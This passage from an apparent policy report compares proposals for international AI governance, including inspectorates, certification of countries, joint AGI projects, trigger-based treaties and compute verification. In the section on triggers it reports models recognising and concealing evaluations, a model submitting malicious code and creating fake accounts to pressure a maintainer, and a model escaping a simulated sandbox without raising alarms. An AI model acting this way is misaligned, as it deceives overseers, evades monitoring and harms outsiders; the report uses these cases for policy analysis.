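Another criticism is that inspectors would come too late. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, object to proposals that test a system only after its developer has built it, because a model might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training and overseers need to be able to stop a run partway. The models responsible for the Hugging Face break-in were still in testing, which supports their point about timing. An inspectorate could respond by licensing a run in stages and stationing staff at the largest data centres, as the draft halt agreements do for medium-sized runs.

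Permanent inspectors might pass a company's methods to a rival. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring, perhaps with AI, could examine large training runs without exposing secrets. They also describe milder options, such as having states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. But self-reporting would be weak protection against a rival with a strong reason to cheat.

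International rule-making is slow, and that problem is harder to solve. Ho and colleagues propose that the agency work with faster expert groups, and that the states with frontier developers deal with urgent risks first. This would save time, but other countries would receive rules they had no part in writing.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A less intrusive agency would check how governments regulate AI companies instead of overseeing the companies itself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify that a country's regulation met minimum international standards. Certified countries could refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips.

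The idea is modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. Both examine how well countries regulate and leave it to other countries to act on the results. Members fund both organizations. Nearly every state belongs to ICAO, which has an elected council and is based in Montreal. The FATF has about 40 members, decides by consensus and has its secretariat in Paris. A small group like the FATF could start sooner. Ho and colleagues note that many non-members follow FATF standards because they think it is in their interest, but warn that a small group may find it harder to recruit other countries later.

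#### One country's path to a certificate

Suppose a country of 20 million people has a growing software industry, two large data centres and no AI regulator. The trade restrictions below come from Trager and colleagues, and the other details are invented to show how certification might work.

1. The organisation publishes its standards. The country passes a law that requires a licence for large training runs, and opens an office to issue licences.
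2. Auditors visit the office. They read the law, go through some licence files and ask how the staff test models. They don't test any models themselves.
3. The office turns out to have four employees and has never refused a licence, so the auditors fail it.
4. Certified countries stop buying products made with the country's AI and stop selling it chips. An accounting-software company loses most of its foreign customers, and the data centres cannot replace chips that fail.
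5. The company and the data-centre owners press the government to act. It hires engineers, the organisation helps to train them, and a second audit succeeds.
6. To keep its certificate, the country may have to impose the same restrictions on countries that remain uncertified.

The last step makes the system grow because each new member raises the cost of staying out. If a country earns $1 billion a year in profit from AI-related exports and a competent regulator costs $50 million, certification pays for itself once certified countries account for more than 5% of those profits. A small exporter would reach that point early.

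The calculation is very different for the United States, which has a huge home market and companies that sell AI other countries want. A group of certified countries without the United States would have to ban American software, which would hurt their own businesses at least as much as American ones. The same is true of China to a lesser extent. Certification could therefore spread good regulation among dozens of countries without changing anything in the two that matter most, unless one of them helped to found the system.

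#### Objections to certification

AI is harder for customs officers to stop than a shipment of cars, because it often crosses borders as an online service or as a few lines of code inside another product. AI also now writes a large share of new software, so "goods whose supply chains used AI" could soon describe almost everything. A workable ban would probably have to name particular developers or models, which would bring the agency close to regulating companies after all.

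Powerful countries could also write standards that suit their own companies, then use the import ban to shield those companies from competition. An excluded country might complain to the World Trade Organization, where the countries enforcing the ban would have to show that safety was their real reason. Publishing the audits would let outsiders see whether auditors had been more lenient with friendly countries.

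Poorer countries are more likely to fail because engineers who can test a frontier model are scarce and expensive. Ho and colleagues would have the agency pay for technical help, which is reasonable as long as the help comes before the sanctions. It would be simpler to demand little from countries with no large data centres. They could pass a basic law against unlicensed training and let others test imported models.

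Finally, the proposal covers civilian AI. A country could earn a perfect certificate for its companies while its army trained whatever it liked.

### A joint project to build the most advanced AI

Some researchers think no regulator could keep up with competing developers, and would prefer to end the competition. Under their proposals, several countries would own the only project allowed to build the most advanced AI. The project could slow down when it found something worrying, because it would have no close competitors.

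#### Forethought's plan

*An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, takes Intelsat as its model. Intelsat began in 1964 as an international consortium that owned communications satellites. Members invested in it and voted roughly in proportion to their stakes, and an American company, Comsat, started with about 61%. The paper includes a plain-English draft of a treaty for "Intelsat for AGI". The draft defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

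The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei. Other countries, including China, could join as non-founding members. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could invest but not vote.

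Members would promise not to train models with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval, and the project could change this limit as methods improved. The limit is a thousand times the ceiling in MIRI's halt agreement. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would need about eight months to reach it, at the precision and utilisation that MIRI assumes. Members would also accept checks to confirm that a large model could do little to automate AI research.

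The project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Investors would fund the project and share the profits. Countries outside the project would also receive some profit and could buy access to its released models, as long as they did not launch cyberattacks on members or train anything above the limit without permission. A country that broke these conditions would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with members.

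#### Who would control the votes

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Non-founding members and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

The United States holds 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone, since they need only a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds. They include the choice of company, the release of a model, the rules built into the AI's character, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. The United States could block any of these but could not pass them alone. With the other eight founders it would have 67%, just over the threshold, so if almost any one of them disagreed, it would need votes from other members.

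This check is weaker than it looks, because some of the equity might carry no votes. Companies have none, and the draft doesn't make clear whether countries that merely receive a share of the 10% reserve can vote. If votes are counted only among those entitled to cast them, the American share rises:

| Equity without votes | US share of votes | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
| --- | --- | --- |
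| None | 52% | 14.7 points |
| The 10% reserve | 57.8% | 8.9 points |
| The reserve, and 12% owned by companies | 66.7% | None |

In the last case the United States could choose the developer, release models and rewrite the treaty on its own. Forethought's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty text omits this requirement. Any later draft should include it.

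#### Keys and kill switches

Forethought adds physical safeguards in case a member ignores the votes. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, for example with a method called Shamir's secret sharing.

The method can be applied to the key that unlocks a model. Suppose that any six of nine founders should be able to recover the key, which is a number *s*. The project picks five random numbers and forms the polynomial

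f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

It gives f(1) to the first founder, f(2) to the second, and so on. Any six of these values determine the curve, and therefore f(0), which is *s*. Five values are compatible with every possible key, so five founders who conspire learn nothing. (Real systems do this with whole numbers modulo a large prime.)

Secret sharing protects a model in storage, but to run the model, the project must unlock it on chips, half of which are in the United States. A government willing to break the treaty could send soldiers to the building while the model was running. The kill switches are meant to guard against this, but Forethought doubts that the United States would accept them. It offers an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Other countries could then destroy much of the project's capacity, but they could not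 stop the American half.

#### Why governments might join

The United States would give up some control over a field it leads. In return it would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also apply pressure. The Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines that every advanced chip factory needs, could threaten to withhold them. Several allies together could threaten to start their own project, as European countries did with Airbus.

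Forethought concedes that many such threats look unlikely now, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AI was about to improve itself very quickly. It wants a design ready in case an event suddenly changes political opinion. That is a sensible reason to draft a treaty early, although believing that AI was about to improve itself might also persuade American leaders to finish developing advanced AI alone.

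China has much less reason to join. Even if it bought all of the 23% on sale, it could not block a major decision by itself. It would have to stop its own frontier training in exchange for a minority stake in a project that the United States dominates. If it refused and kept training above the limit, members would cut off AI-related trade with it. The Chinese government would see the plan more as an American coalition's attempt to win the AI race than as a way to end it.

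#### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a stricter monopoly, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. They suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP for everybody else, with national regulators supervising somewhat smaller runs. Cloud-computing companies would block forbidden runs. MAGIC might begin with the United States, China and some supporting countries, but would promise from the start that all others could join. Members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated.

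MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that researchers could prove they were safe. It would build stronger models only if that proof succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Member countries would share the benefits, beginning with specialised scientific AI that might help cure diseases. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil describe a similar consortium and would allow innovation to proceed once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe.

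The site would be among the most secure on Earth, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would work without an internet connection, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy conflicts with open membership. As a compromise, they propose that every country could join the moratorium but fewer could take part in the most sensitive research. Most members would have to trust the minority who could see what the project was doing.

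Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to a moratorium. That omission matters more now than in 2023, because dozens of existing models exceed their proposed limit and the companies that made them are worth far more. Starting again from GPT-4 would also mean giving up years of progress, at least for new models, and nobody has yet proved a general-purpose model safe in the way MAGIC would require.

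#### Objections to a monopoly

The most serious objection to an international project is the concentration of power. Whoever controlled the only superintelligence might not need to obey a treaty. Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, since each member will demand protection against the others. This is a good argument for choosing a coalition over a purely American project, but a weaker one for choosing it over several regulated companies that compete with one another. Forethought itself lists concentration of power among its main doubts about an international project. It has become more hesitant since it first drafted the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

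A monopoly could also make mistakes that nobody else could correct. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. This would help research but give spies more places to steal a model from.

Bureaucracy is a greater risk for a single international AI project than for an agency that only licenses or inspects. Slow licensing makes companies wait, but a slow project would lose its lead if a secret rival moved faster, and that lead is the main reason to have the project.

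Poorer countries would receive only a little from Forethought's reserve. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and about 195 countries shared the reserve, a country of 20 million people would get roughly $380 million, or $19 a person. The American stake would bring in about $1,500 for each American. Forethought acknowledges that the voting system underrepresents most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the best that the United States would accept. MAGIC makes the more generous promise of an equitable distribution, but a formula for sharing future wealth would be harder to devise.

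### Which functions can share one agency

A single body could in principle set standards, inspect companies, conduct research and build models. Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions that would divide this work. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science of AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries meet them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them the computing power and models they need.

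Research combines easily with most of the other functions. A commission that summarises the science could run experiments where there is little evidence, and a collaborative that builds models would have to study their safety anyway. Providing access to AI can also support regulation, because the agency can offer it as a reward to countries that accept inspections. The IAEA partly does this by helping its members with nuclear medicine and power.

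But rewarding countries with access to advanced AI can undermine the rules. The technology has both peaceful and military uses, so a collaborative that shared it widely might spread the abilities that inspectors were trying to contain. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding countries that are likely to misuse the technology, or requiring members to accept the rules. Either would help with security but leave out some of the people the collaborative was supposed to serve.

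Scientific assessment needs to be somewhat separate from enforcement, because governments would fight over a finding that a model is dangerous if it automatically led to sanctions. Ho and colleagues therefore want a buffer between the commission's experts and policymakers, and recommend that the experts inform policy without prescribing it.

Building AI and licensing it are probably the worst functions to combine in one agency. Forethought's project would decide whether anyone else could train a model above 10^27 FLOP, although each approval might create a competitor. It would also judge the safety of its own models. Congress split up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A joint AI project could avoid this conflict if a separate inspectorate, with its own budget and staff, had the power to stop the project.

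The table compares the three designs, using existing agencies where a proposal borrows from them.

| | Inspectorate | Certification of countries | Joint project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Open to all states, but useless without the United States and China | A club like the FATF, or nearly all states, as in ICAO | Forethought: nine founders, others may invest. MAGIC: open to all |
| Voting | IAEA: 35-seat board, mostly by simple majority | FATF: consensus. ICAO: elected council | Forethought: by equity, with 52% for the United States |
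| Powers | Inspects data centres, audits developers, restricts deployment | Audits national regulators | Builds the most advanced AI and controls or bans rival projects |
| Funding | Compulsory contributions, plus voluntary money for technical help | Contributions from members | Forethought: investment, repaid from profits |
| Sanctions | Loss of agency help, then a report to the Security Council | Trade restrictions by certified countries | Loss of chips; under Forethought's plan, also of profits and AI-related trade |
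| Host | IAEA: Vienna | FATF: Paris. ICAO: Montreal | Forethought: half the computing power in the United States. MAGIC: a neutral country such as Singapore |
| Main weakness | Cannot recover a copied model or compel a great power | Little hold over the United States and China | Concentrates power in whoever controls the project |

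## Agreements whose restrictions begin at a set trigger

Halt and oversight agreements require governments to give something up on the first day. A conditional agreement requires less at first because its strict rules take effect only after a defined event, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test.

A set trigger lets governments sign the same text without first agreeing on how great the danger is. For a government that sees only a 5% chance that the trigger event will ever happen, the expected burden is a twentieth of what the restrictions would impose if they took effect. A government that is sure the event is coming expects the restrictions to begin at about the time it thinks the world will need them.

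The drawback is that the treaty lets states race until the trigger is reached. A state can stockpile chips and hire researchers while it waits, and the state closest to the trigger when the rules begin has the most to lose by obeying them.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a treaty of this kind in *Time* magazine in 2024. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten worked out the provisions a year later in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Under their treaty, a training run that crosses a compute threshold triggers audits, and a subsequent finding of unacceptable risk triggers a pause.

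The treaty leaves the figure for the threshold to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They would set it, revise it and decide how to count the computation. Under the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, regulation would begin at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand.

Above the threshold, developers would face three audits:

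- **Models.** Public testers would look for dangerous abilities and try to provoke bad behaviour, at intervals during training that the institutes approve. They would have access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The institutes could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims for less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a new reactor's core suffers damage.
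- **Information security.** Auditors would check whether an attacker could steal the model, since a thief could strip out its safety filters.
- **Governance.** Auditors would examine how a company handles risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing employees.

Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would not exempt an international laboratory such as MAGIC. Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China.

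If an institute determines that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member state must make sure that the developer pauses. The text is less clear about what happens when an institute can't tell. It first says that the institutes should be convinced a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a doubtful result would stop the model. But it then requires a pause only if they determine that the model does pose such a risk, so the same result would let it continue. The treaty also sets no penalty for failing a security or governance audit, and has no procedure for appeals or for ending a pause.

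Secrecy is another difficulty, because an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. The institutes would therefore have to accept one another's results. China, for example, would have to trust an American agency to decide whether an American company had to stop. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

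### MIRI's six stages

Another way to delay the strict rules is to approach them gradually. An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
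2. The two governments set up secure communication channels. Each year they confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems, with the hardware and data centres behind them but not the models themselves. They also notify each other before very large training runs.
3. They negotiate the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and the restrictions on chips and research, and test ways to check how chips are being used.
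4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely.

The plan sets no date, test or event that would move governments from one stage to the next, so it is a plan for diplomacy rather than a conditional agreement. The hardest step is from the second stage to the third, because governments would go from sharing information to shutting down their own companies' main business. A conditional treaty could make that step easier. During the second stage, governments could sign the rules of the fourth and agree on what would trigger them.

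### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Who would measure it | How it could fail | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a late alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | Cloud companies, chip inspectors | Developers move computation to stages that don't count | Harmless models wait for permission | Efficient models stay below the line |
| Tested capability | National institutes or a treaty agency | A developer withholds the model, or the model underperforms | A safe project stops | Someone may already have copied the model |
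| Speed-up of AI research | Developers, with outside reviewers | The developer controls the data | Useful research stops over a statistical error | Governments have less time to react |
| Incident | Investigators | Nobody notices or reports it | A minor accident stops an industry | People have already suffered harm |

#### Training computation

Developers plan large training runs in advance, so a compute trigger can take effect before a dangerous model exists. Inspectors can also check compute by counting chips. The trigger will raise many false alarms, because many large models are harmless. False alarms are tolerable if the trigger leads to an audit, as in the conditional treaty, but damaging if it leads to a ban.

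The threshold also goes out of date. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold that states review annually will be three times too high by the next review. If they review it every two months, roughly as some researchers recommend, it would be only about 20% too high. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to include later refinement and the computation a model uses when answering. If a treaty counted only the main run, developers would have a reason to use more computation for refinement and answering.

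#### Tested capability

A capability test measures something closer to what governments fear, but its results are hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that can't answer questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be no use to someone trying to make a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of what non-experts can do with a model's help.

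Even an accurate test would produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models were rare. Suppose 2 of the next 100 large models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It would give about 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false. Requiring a second, equally accurate and independent test to agree would cut the false share to about 13%, but the pair would miss almost one dangerous model in five.

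The tests would not be independent, though, if a model recognised both of them and behaved differently. In one pre-release test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. More worryingly, in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own audit, a judge model linked signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Nobody has published a good estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

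Testers cannot rely on a model to tell them when it recognizes a test. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Testers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer models need to write less. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that help people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

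Testers also need access to the model. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. A treaty could solve this problem for companies by making testing compulsory, but not for a government that trains models in secret. Test results can also become outdated. Scher and colleagues note that someone may discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better, so a model below the threshold in March could be above it in June without further training.

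#### Measured speed-up of AI research

AI systems that speed up AI research leave governments less time to respond to everything else, so a speed-up is a natural trigger for restrictions. Anthropic's safety policy already includes such a trigger, and the events of 2026 show how hard it would be to write one into a treaty.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra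 of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

If METR is right about July, the announcement came almost four months late. At twice the old pace, AI would have advanced as much in that time as it previously did in nearly eight months.

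METR had unusually good access. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They still could not settle on a precise number:

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace since October 2025, compared with before | Multiple |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark index, main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
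| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If a treaty's restrictions began at 2.0, a government that wanted them to take effect could defend an estimate of 2.8, while one that didn't could defend 1.4. Even if governments settled how fast models were improving, they would still need to agree on how much of the gain came from AI, which METR guessed was about 80%.

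Other measures don't resolve the dispute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics, so a treaty's drafters could decide the answer by choosing the metric. Surveys provide even weaker evidence. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's survey of its own staff, which was part of the argument in the company's February risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk.

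Anthropic kept secret most of the evidence that METR found most informative, removing it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because it could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable commercial precaution, but it would be a serious problem for a treaty, because the data needed to prove to China that AI R&D had sped up would also help Chinese companies speed up their own.

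Anthropic's use of forecasts also makes more sense for a company than for a treaty. A company that acts on a forecast avoids reacting too late, and it doesn't have to convince anyone else. Under a treaty, a government could forecast that a rival's next model would be dangerous and say nothing about its own, and no inspector could prove the forecast wrong.

#### An actual incident

An incident leaves evidence that people outside the laboratory can examine, but it is hard to decide which incidents should count. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) called this serious but found that it caused no real-world harm. It would not have met a trigger that required deaths or heavy financial losses, but it would have met one that covered any unauthorised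 attack on outsiders, as would the break-in at Hugging Face that month.

Incidents can also go unnoticed. AISI asked a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, to escape from a simulated secure environment while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. The model refused in 64% of runs. ifeng reports that in the weakest environment, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

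An incident trigger might make this worse by discouraging disclosure. AISI published an account of its own accident, but it might have hesitated if publication would have shut down the industry it worked with. Scholefield and colleagues want the law to require companies to report incidents, partly because people may support restrictions only after they see concrete harm. An incident trigger seems to need such a law, but a legal duty to report works best when someone else can detect a failure to comply. A government might also provoke an accident abroad to stop a rival.

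### From a test result to a pause

Suppose that a conditional treaty adopts Righetti's idea of a randomised trial. Two groups of 100 non-experts attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. One group has the internet, and the other also has the model. Development must pause if the model at least doubles the success rate. (The rule and the numbers are invented, but the main steps follow the conditional treaty.)

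1. **A cloud company reports that a training run has crossed the compute threshold.** The company could under-report, and a military data centre might not report at all.
2. **The developer hands over the model.** It could delay, or supply a weaker version.
3. **The national institute runs the trial.** Its government could cut its budget or leave the director's post empty. The model could also recognise the trial and give poor advice.
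4. **The institute decides whether the result meets the rule.** Twelve people succeed with the internet alone and 31 with the model, so the model multiplies the success rate by 2.6. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.7. The developer argues that the true figure may be below 2, and the treaty's authors forgot to say whether the estimate or the lower bound counts.
5. **Institutes in other countries accept the finding.** They could refuse, especially if they haven't had access to the model.
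6. **The pause begins without a vote.** The developer's government still has to enforce it, and could decline. A court could suspend the order.
7. **Inspectors confirm that the training has stopped.** The host country could keep them out.

Only the sixth step is automatic. The treaty would remove the vote, so political disputes would shift to the measurements before that step and the enforcement after it. Under the MIRI agreement, governments would dispute more of the decision openly. Its technical body could tighten a threshold in response to a worrying test, but the United States or China could veto the change.

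The World Trade Organization shows the value and limits of an automatic rule. Since 1995 it has adopted rulings in trade disputes unless every member agrees to reject them, so the losing country can't block a ruling by voting against it. The United States got around this rule by refusing to let the organisation appoint appeal judges, and from December 2019 there were too few to hear a case.

### The World Health Organization's emergency declarations

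The nearest working precedent for a formal alarm is in the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. A government that detects an unusual outbreak must answer four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. The WHO's Director-General then consults a committee of experts and the country concerned before deciding whether to declare an international emergency, and no country can veto the decision.

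The declarations have sometimes come late. The WHO reported Ebola in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August, when the disease had killed nearly a thousand people. In January 2020 its expert advisers were divided over the new coronavirus, and the WHO declared an emergency a week after their first meeting. Many governments then did little until March. In July 2022 the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox although most of the advisory committee opposed it.

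Precise numerical triggers have failed too. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would release money during an epidemic. For Ebola, they would pay out only if at least 20 people died in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but never met that condition, so the bonds paid nothing for it.

Several European governments had contracts to buy influenza vaccine that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. The WHO declared one in June 2009, but the disease proved milder than the governments had feared, and they were left with millions of doses they didn't need.

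A WHO emergency declaration brings only recommendations, which governments can ignore. Similarly, the institution proposed in the leaders' call of September 2026 would only convene states when a threshold was crossed. Governments can let one official declare an emergency over their objections because the declaration obliges them to do so little. They would want much more control over the decision if it could shut down their largest data centres.

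## Engineering studies of whether compliance could be checked

A pause that begins automatically is of little use unless somebody can confirm that training has stopped. Every design described so far needs inspectors who can establish where a country's AI chips are, what they are running, and whether the country has any undeclared facilities.

Suppose the United States and China each hand over a list of data centres. Inspectors visit each site, count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records. They then work out how much computation the chips could have done since the last visit, and subtract the work they have confirmed as permitted. Researchers call this compute accounting. A site passes if

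(chips × hours × operations per chip-hour) − confirmed work < the treaty's limit.

A strict limit on training compute leaves inspectors very little room for error. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 560,000 chip-hours, or 0.8% of the total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the site's chip-hours. A developer could also spread a run over several months or sites, so small gaps in the accounts could add up to a forbidden run. Under Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP, a forbidden run would occupy the whole site for nearly eight months, and inspectors could catch it with much rougher accounts.

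Undeclared facilities are a separate problem, because nobody tells the inspectors where to start.

### Two reviews and what they assume

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that a government has submitted the right model for testing. It concludes that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice. Most of the technical methods still need years of research, but inspectors inside data centres can often make up for missing technology.

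Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders are committed to the agreement and that any cheater is a well-funded state. These assumptions are in some tension, since a government that planned to cheat would want to restrict inspectors' access.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on interviews with 18 experts and focused more narrowly on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They think states could eventually become confident that nobody was breaking rules on work at that scale. But a thousand H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 to 23 days, and the MIRI draft would monitor clusters as small as 17 chips. Baker and colleagues' optimism therefore applies much better to an oversight agreement with a high limit than to a halt.

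Both reviews are design studies. The researchers read the literature, consulted experts and reasoned about how a cheater might respond. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build many of the devices, and nobody has seriously tried to defeat a working version. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

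### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers:

| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside AI chips | Work that differs from the owner's declaration, from traces that the chip logs | Some versions are already common, but checking a treaty needs further research | One side may distrust the chip's supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
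| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't match the declared work | Engineers must still design the taps and the analysis, but could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | More activity than the declared work can explain | Engineers could add them to existing data centres after more research | Inspectors probably need separate, trusted computers to check the declarations |
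| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about, including hidden sites | Ready, with precedents | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what a site or project does | Ready, with precedents | People can lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects, through informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Already in use, and a state can act alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

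Even weak layers of verification could be effective in combination. If each of six layers had a 40% chance of exposing a violation and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%. But real layers would sometimes fail together. A secret project with a small, loyal staff, for example, would produce fewer whistleblowers, fewer revealing interviews and fewer informants for foreign spies.

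Physical inspection can replace some of the technology for checking compliance. Chips that report their own location would be convenient, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They could also limit what chips can do by restricting how they are connected. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions, because sending text takes little data, but it could not efficiently join others in a large training run, which requires chips to exchange far more. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's code.

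An inspector standing beside a rack can't see what the chips are computing. If sensors and records leave doubt, the remaining option is to switch the chips off, as the MIRI draft requires. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for chips in monitored facilities. That seems technically sound, but it works only while the host government lets inspectors stay.

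The reviews give few schedules. Scher and Thiergart think that in under two years engineers could design and test one version of a tamper-resistant device that sits beside a chip and checks its work, and could then add it to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues' summary lists the open research problems without dates or prices. Location checks have the clearest costs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. At 2025 prices, $12.5 million would buy about 400 H100s, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

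### Finding the chips

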